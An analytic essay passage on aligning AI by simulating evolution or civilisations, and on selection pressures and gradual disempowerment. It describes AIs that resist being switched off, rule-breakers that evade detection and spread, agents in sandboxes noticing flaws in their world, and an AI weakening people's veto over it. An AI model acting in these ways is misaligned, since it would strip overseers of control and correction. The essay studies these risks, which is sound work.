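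The agents might also build a dangerous AI. Kwa suggests warning them about alignment, giving them no economic reason to build AI, and stopping the simulation if they try. One reader replied that the danger would come after the agents escaped. Competition in the real world might then favour minds without social instincts, and it would hardly matter whether the agents built such minds or became them.

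The same reader thought the plan could succeed only by a very low standard, roughly that the AI be no worse than a violent, hot-tempered human who had grown up on another planet. An AI might meet that standard without evolution. Another reader pointed out that humans do each other great harm, often while trying to help. This objection would apply even to a perfect rerun of human evolution. Every dictator's values came from that same process, so reproducing the species would not determine how a very powerful member of it would act.

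### Whether a small mistake ruins everything

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. People often compare this to dialling a ten-digit telephone number, where getting nine digits right does not reach someone 90% like your friend. An AI with every human value except the love of novelty, for example, might work out the best possible experience and have everyone repeat it forever.

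Part of the disagreement is about whether the components of human value add or multiply. Suppose ten things matter, and an evolved species cares about each of them 90% as much as people do. The future keeps 90% of its value if the components add, but only about 35% if they multiply. If they multiply, a species that lacked one of them would produce a future with no value. Kwa takes seriously the possibility that fewer than 100 features of human evolution would be enough to secure half the value. If 100 features multiplied, a simulation would have to get each of them about 99.3% right to keep half the value.

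*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* gives a reason to expect less fragility. Quintin Pope's theory is that human values look complicated because they result from bargaining between many fairly simple brain circuits with different goals. If the circuit for seeking company became a little stronger than the one for seeking food, a person would see friends more often but would still eat. So getting the strengths slightly wrong need not be a disaster. The theory is less reassuring if a circuit, such as one for sympathy, never evolves at all.

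Similar values can also lead to very different decisions in situations that no ancestor faced. One of Kwa's readers pointed out that members of the same online forum disagree about whether simulated minds matter morally. Someone who thinks they matter might fill the universe with happy simulated people, which others on the forum would see as the end of humanity. Those others might allow a future in which most human minds were suffering characters in violent video games. If people with nearly the same genes and culture could make such different worlds, a species that shared only our instincts could too.

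### Where kindness came from

*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that human kindness began as a shortcut for predicting who was a friend and who was about to betray you. Our ancestors had similar brains, so evolution could reuse each person's own brain to imagine what others felt. People also began to feel some of what they imagined, which is why they wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe.

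The supplement describes this story as a guess that is probably too simple. If it is roughly right, though, other intelligent species might not have this kind of empathy. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups might have evolved to track exactly how closely they were related. If they helped each other in proportion to relatedness, a sister who shared 50% of their genes would get four times as much help as a cousin who shared 12.5%, and a stranger would get none.

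Accidents of culture also shape a society's values. The supplement credits the Christian belief that God made all people with an important role in ending most slavery, and suggests that some other histories would probably not have led people to the idea of equal moral worth. But Christians also owned slaves and defended slavery for centuries, which makes the example less clear. With only one human history to examine, nobody can tell whether another religion, or none, would have led to the same values.

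According to the supplement, it would be sad but not shocking if only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves, but an evolved society would still be more likely to be kind than an AI trained on artificial tasks and human text. That supports Kwa's preference for evolution over ordinary training, although a 1% chance is a poor basis for giving such a society control of the Earth. Language models learn a lot about human values from text, but an AI can know what people value without sharing those values.

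### What repeated games can produce

Another of Kwa's readers argued that evolution is unnecessary, because most human values may arise wherever agents play repeated games in which everyone can gain. The reader thought that keeping an AI from turning on people would mostly require giving it a preference for outcomes that benefit everyone, a dislike of cheating, a habit of treating others as it would like to be treated, and respect for weaker creatures. Researchers could test the argument by training agents in many such games and seeing which values appear.

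The networks that evolved tit-for-tat in the experiment by McNally and colleagues give this some support. Players got 6 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator 1. Suppose *w* is the chance that another round follows. Against tit-for-tat, a constant cooperator can expect 6/(1 − *w*) points in total, and a constant defector 7 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating therefore scores higher even when the chance of another round is modest, as long as it is above 0.2.

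But this works only because the other player can retaliate. Against a player who must always cooperate, defecting earns 7 points a round and cooperating earns 6. A superintelligence might have this advantage over humans. The reader saw this problem and did not expect ordinary cooperative games to produce respect for weaker creatures. The suggested remedy was a game in which players don't know in advance whether they will be the human or the animal in a given round. If the strong player exploits the weak one, they get 7 and 1, an average of 4. If both cooperate, they get 6 each, so a player who could get either role should prefer cooperation.

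Agents might learn real concern for the weak from such a game, or they might learn only to treat the weak well in case they are weak next time. That second motive would give a superintelligence no reason to treat humans well, because it would know that it was not going to become a human in the next round. Leaky empathy would be more useful here because it extends to those who can never repay or punish us, as when people wince at an animal's pain.

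### Giving control to a simulated civilisation

In a 2018 post, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano considered deliberately handing the world over to a simulated civilisation. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* later analysed the idea. Developers would simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. The simulated people would run perhaps a thousand times faster than us and could soon overtake us. Christiano called the strategy implausible and used it mainly to ask which unaligned AIs would be acceptable successors.

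The argument depends on the golden rule. If every civilisation gave its world to one it had simulated, each would also receive a world from somebody else. That might be better for all of them than a 10% risk of extinction from trying to build an aligned AI. Selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their own, so the simulators should release only those that would make the same offer to others. If one in ten passed this test, finding one would take about ten simulations.

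One reader objected that judging an alien society's character might be as hard as alignment itself. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could study the aliens under a huge range of conditions, and could even recruit some of them to explain the rest. However, a society that suspected it was being tested would have a strong reason to behave well. Christiano guessed that good successors might recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, but thought that more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. Aligned AI remained the better choice because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

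Jacob Cannell has proposed raising altruistic agents in a closed simulation without rerunning evolution, much as the Wright brothers learned how to turn an aircraft by watching birds rather than evolving them. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* describes a similar closed world, whose inhabitants would not know that they were simulated. The people outside would eventually "promote" the most ethical inhabitants and tell the rest the truth about their world. But as the agents became faster and cleverer, people would find it harder to monitor them, and the agents would be more likely to notice flaws in their world, so the test of their character would become less reliable as they became more dangerous.

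### Wild and domesticated AI

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI will undergo natural selection even if nobody sets out to rerun evolution. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, which is all that selection needs. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options, so it may win more business and more imitators. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

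In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet these conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, a system that serves them slightly better should spread, as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos also argued. Selection can then favor altruism in a purely functional sense, meaning that an AI helps others at some disadvantage to itself and is copied for it, but need not have kind motives.

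Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also discuss whether market competition could make AI selfish against everyone's wishes. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and crashes ruin reputations. AI would be harder to regulate because it has a far wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand. Passengers also share the risk of a crash with the airline's staff, whereas customers may have no reason to avoid an AI that makes money for its owner by harming strangers.

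Whether honesty spreads among evolving AI systems can depend on how often people detect cheating. Suppose systems that secretly break rules gain 5% more copies per generation than honest ones. If people find and withdraw more than about 5% of the offenders each generation, honesty spreads. If they find only 1%, the offenders grow by about 4% per generation relative to the honest systems, and go from one in a thousand systems to half in about 180 generations. That would take 15 years at one generation a month, or 30 hours at one every ten minutes. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfishness would build up like this without designers noticing and selecting against it. They may be right while people inspect each generation, but the offenders that hide best would escape detection and reproduce.

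Like Hendrycks, they expect that if AI "went feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human control, many generations of competition would produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. This is a problem for Kwa's plan, because a faithful rerun of evolution would be that kind of competition. The closer the simulation was to nature, the more likely it would be to produce selfishness as well as sympathy. Breeding the final generations for kindness would domesticate them only if the breeders could tell which individuals were kind.

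Boudry and Friederich also expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows, since a superintelligent AI would plan its own development. But people can plan too, and they still get into arms races that none of them wanted, because individual foresight doesn't give the group control over where competition leads.

### Institutions that no longer need people

On the society route, human values can lose influence even if no new mind evolves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by doing the work. If AI does the work instead, people may still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions may lose their reasons to respond.

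In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI replaced that work, profits would go to whoever owned the machines, or to the machines themselves, and companies would produce what those owners or machines wanted. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay comfortable but control less and less, from an extreme one in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

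States depend on their citizens in a similar way. Suppose that citizens' work provides 90% of a government's revenue, and closing the schools would eventually make citizens 20% less productive. Closing them would cost the government 18% of its revenue. If citizens' work provided only 10% and taxes on AI the rest, the loss would be 2%. A government that spent 5% of its revenue on schools would then save more than it lost by closing them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil money, which often respond less to their citizens. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any.

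An idea that destroyed the people who held it would eventually run out of believers, and this has limited human culture. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other would not face that limit. People also cannot rely on one institution to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend less on the companies but more on the state, at a time when the state was coming to need people less.

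The whole society could move away from what people wanted even if no AI had bad aims and each system did what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the argument to everyday chatbot use. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but the AI leads those people to judgements that don't reflect their own values, important work may come to reflect those values less and less. Competition may not be necessary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI that sincerely pursued human welfare could find it rational to weaken people's power to overrule it. Their vetoes would obstruct its plans, and its measure of welfare might give very little weight to the loss of that power.

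In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out society's resistance. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of opinion. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause upheaval long before AI was capable of taking control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It might stop the decline or do great damage of its own.

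The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken opposition. The timing of resistance may therefore matter as much as its strength. Workers who strike and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd have power while their employer or government needs them. If people waited until machines had taken over both jobs, they could still vote and protest, but they would have much less to withhold.
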